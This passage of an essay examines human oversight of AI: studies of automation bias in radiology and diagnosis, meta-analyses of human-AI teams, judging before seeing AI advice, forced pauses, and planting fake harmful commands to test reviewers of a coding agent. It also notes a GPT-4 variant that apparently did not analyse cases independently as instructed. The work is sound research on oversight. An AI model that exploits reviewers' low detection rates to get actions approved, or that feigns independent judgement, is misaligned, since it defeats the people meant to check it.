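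*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both ways, and the AI sometimes marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Inexperienced readers called the falsely marked scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal either way. This suggests that expertise can protect people from false alarms, but 30 readings per group provide little evidence of how reliably it does so.

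These results are compatible with the Swedish ones. A system that is right about nearly every image can mislead a radiologist badly on the few it gets wrong and still improve screening overall. MASAI also limited the damage from AI errors by having the radiologist form a view of the image before turning on the AI's marks, and by keeping low-scoring images in human review. If the system gave a cancer a score of 3, one radiologist could still find it, although the low score might have made them look less carefully.

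### When people improve on the machine

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the arrangements, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like an overseer.

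To compare such different tasks, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

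Whether combining people with AI helped depended heavily on which performed better alone. The combination outperformed either one alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one series of experiments. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. The AI was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people were 81% accurate, and the two together were 90% accurate. The AI alone got 27 of every 100 bird pictures wrong, and people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

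If a wrong correction does as much harm as a missed error, and we ignore the time and effort of checking, a reviewer improves accuracy only when *p·d* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*f*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the reviewer's detection rate and *f* is their false alarm rate. If the AI is wrong 27% of the time, the reviewer's detection rate must be more than 2.7 times their false alarm rate. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the detection rate must be more than 99 times the false alarm rate. On tasks like these, a useful reviewer may therefore become harmful as models improve, even if the reviewer doesn't change.

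For safety, though, a missed error is often far worse than a wrong correction. Suppose a reviewer of 1,000 decisions corrects two dangerous errors and wrongly changes 20 correct decisions. Accuracy falls by 1.8 percentage points, but the review still does more good than harm if a dangerous error is more than ten times as bad as a wrong correction. Most of the experiments measured accuracy or something similar, so they can't show how often a reviewer prevents the few errors that matter most.

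The experiments also varied enormously, and all predate current AI systems. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Results were better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, than on decisions. Only three experiments divided the parts of a task between the AI and the person in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on. MASAI, in which the AI did the sorting and radiologists made the decision, is stronger evidence for dividing work this way.

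Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these findings are too pessimistic. They re-examined the 74 papers that reported the experiments and found that most gave participants little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and never told participants whether they were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included any conditions with such feedback.

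When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30), although the estimate was uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse than the better one alone (*g* = −0.31). Berger and colleagues argue that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether to believe it.

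None of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The result does fit the experiment on silent defects in code, where participants fixed more of the defects after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. But overseers of a reliable system seldom get this kind of feedback.

### Judging before seeing the answer

A widely recommended safeguard is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. The pilots who sketched their own routes effectively did this, and they noticed an uncertainty that the others overlooked. Several experiments have since directly tested whether the order matters.

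In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. The set-up imitated a system in Catalonia that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending and has officials confirm or change the rating. A supposed AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third.

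On the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. Most of this benefit disappeared when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. At that step 43% of them were right, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group. Few people in either group accepted the AI's view, but 67 of the 150 moved to "medium" probability, which the evidence did not support either.

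When the AI was right, 63% of people who saw its answer first judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen it. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer therefore protects people from bad advice but also keeps them from benefiting from good advice, at least until they see it.

Experts show a weaker version of the same pattern. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 animal X-rays for 33 possible findings, with an AI that flagged the findings it rated as likely. Those who saw the flags from the start agreed with 71% of them, and those who first made their own diagnoses agreed with 65%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%, while the AI alone reached 94%.

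On findings radiologists usually agree about, judging before seeing the AI's flags raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. At these rates, judging first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The differences are too small to give a precise threshold, but a good AI would be wrong far less often than that. Judging first may also make people stick to their answers. After seeing the flags, these radiologists changed only about 5% of the verdicts that differed from the AI's.

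In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors diagnosed difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who gave their own opinion first scored 75% on average before they saw the AI's, and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The difference between the groups' final scores was not significant, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Neither group did better than the AI alone.

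The trial also raised doubts about the model's independence. When doctors pasted in their own answers, the model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, but the researchers saw signs in the transcripts that it did not. An AI that has read the reviewer's opinion may repeat the reviewer's mistake. To get two independent judgements, a designer has to keep the AI and the reviewer from seeing each other's answers until both have finished.

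Judging first can still be useful, most of all when the machine is fairly often wrong, when its errors do much more harm than the reviewer's, or when someone compares the two judgements and investigates any disagreement. In the Spanish experiment, people who had judged correctly often abandoned their answer as soon as they saw a different one, which suggests why that last step matters.

### Forced pauses

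An easier way to make people think is to stop them from answering immediately. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave people 30 school science questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, people chose an answer, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

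In one version, anyone whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's suggestion before making the final choice. With the wait, they switched to a wrong answer less often and their accuracy improved. Showing people with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not make them noticeably more willing to accept good advice.

The pause came only when people were most likely to accept too many of the AI's suggestions. In a related experiment, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested arguments against the AI's suggestion. Showing these only at moments of high trust worked better than showing them every time, perhaps because people stopped closely reading arguments that always appeared.

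A program for everyday use would have to detect when trust is too high without asking users after every decision. The researchers tried to infer trust from how people had behaved and how often the AI had been right, but none of their methods identified high trust reliably. The experiment also had only about 30 people in each condition, who took part online for small bonuses.

In the coding example, pausing on every command to lengthen each check from 20 to 30 seconds would add almost 28 hours of reviewing. The reviewer's detection rate would have to rise from 13.6% to 20.4% to stop as many harmful commands per hour. Users may also reject the pause. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the measures that best reduced overreliance were often those people found most frustrating or cumbersome. Many Claude Code sessions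 already run with all prompts turned off, and a delay would give more users a reason to turn them off.

### Planted errors at the airport

Airport baggage screeners rarely see real threats, so airports add recorded X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of some passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes this system. Many countries require it, and airports use it to improve screeners' detection and to identify those who miss too many threats.

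Planting errors addresses three problems. The reviewer encounters errors more often, can learn immediately about a miss, and leaves a record the employer can use to estimate *d*.

Planting 90 harmless imitations of harmful commands among the 10,000 in the example would take the reviewer only another half hour, and would raise the share of harmful-looking commands from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. If the reviewer caught 13.6% of the imitations, the employer would know the reviewer's true catch rate to within about seven percentage points.

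One harmful-looking command in 100 may still be too few to keep people alert. In the baggage experiment, volunteers missed about 30% of the tools when they appeared at that rate. Making half of the commands harmful-looking would require planting nearly 10,000, which would double the reviewer's work. More frequent targets may also make people raise more false alarms.

How well the method works also depends on how realistic the planted images are. Some contain visual flaws or show implausible situations, so Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate the realism of a sample. A screener who learns to spot the flaws will score well on the test without getting better at finding real weapons. The study did not measure how many more real threats screeners catch because of the planted images.

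Realism would be harder with an AI agent. A gun looks much the same in any suitcase, but whether a command is harmful can depend on what the user asked for an hour earlier. Planted commands taken from a fixed list of dangerous ones would test whether people notice obviously destructive commands, which a classifier already does well. To test what people can add, a planted command would have to look reasonable but go just beyond what this user wanted. Whoever writes it would need to know the user's intentions, and the program would have to make sure that approving it had no effect.
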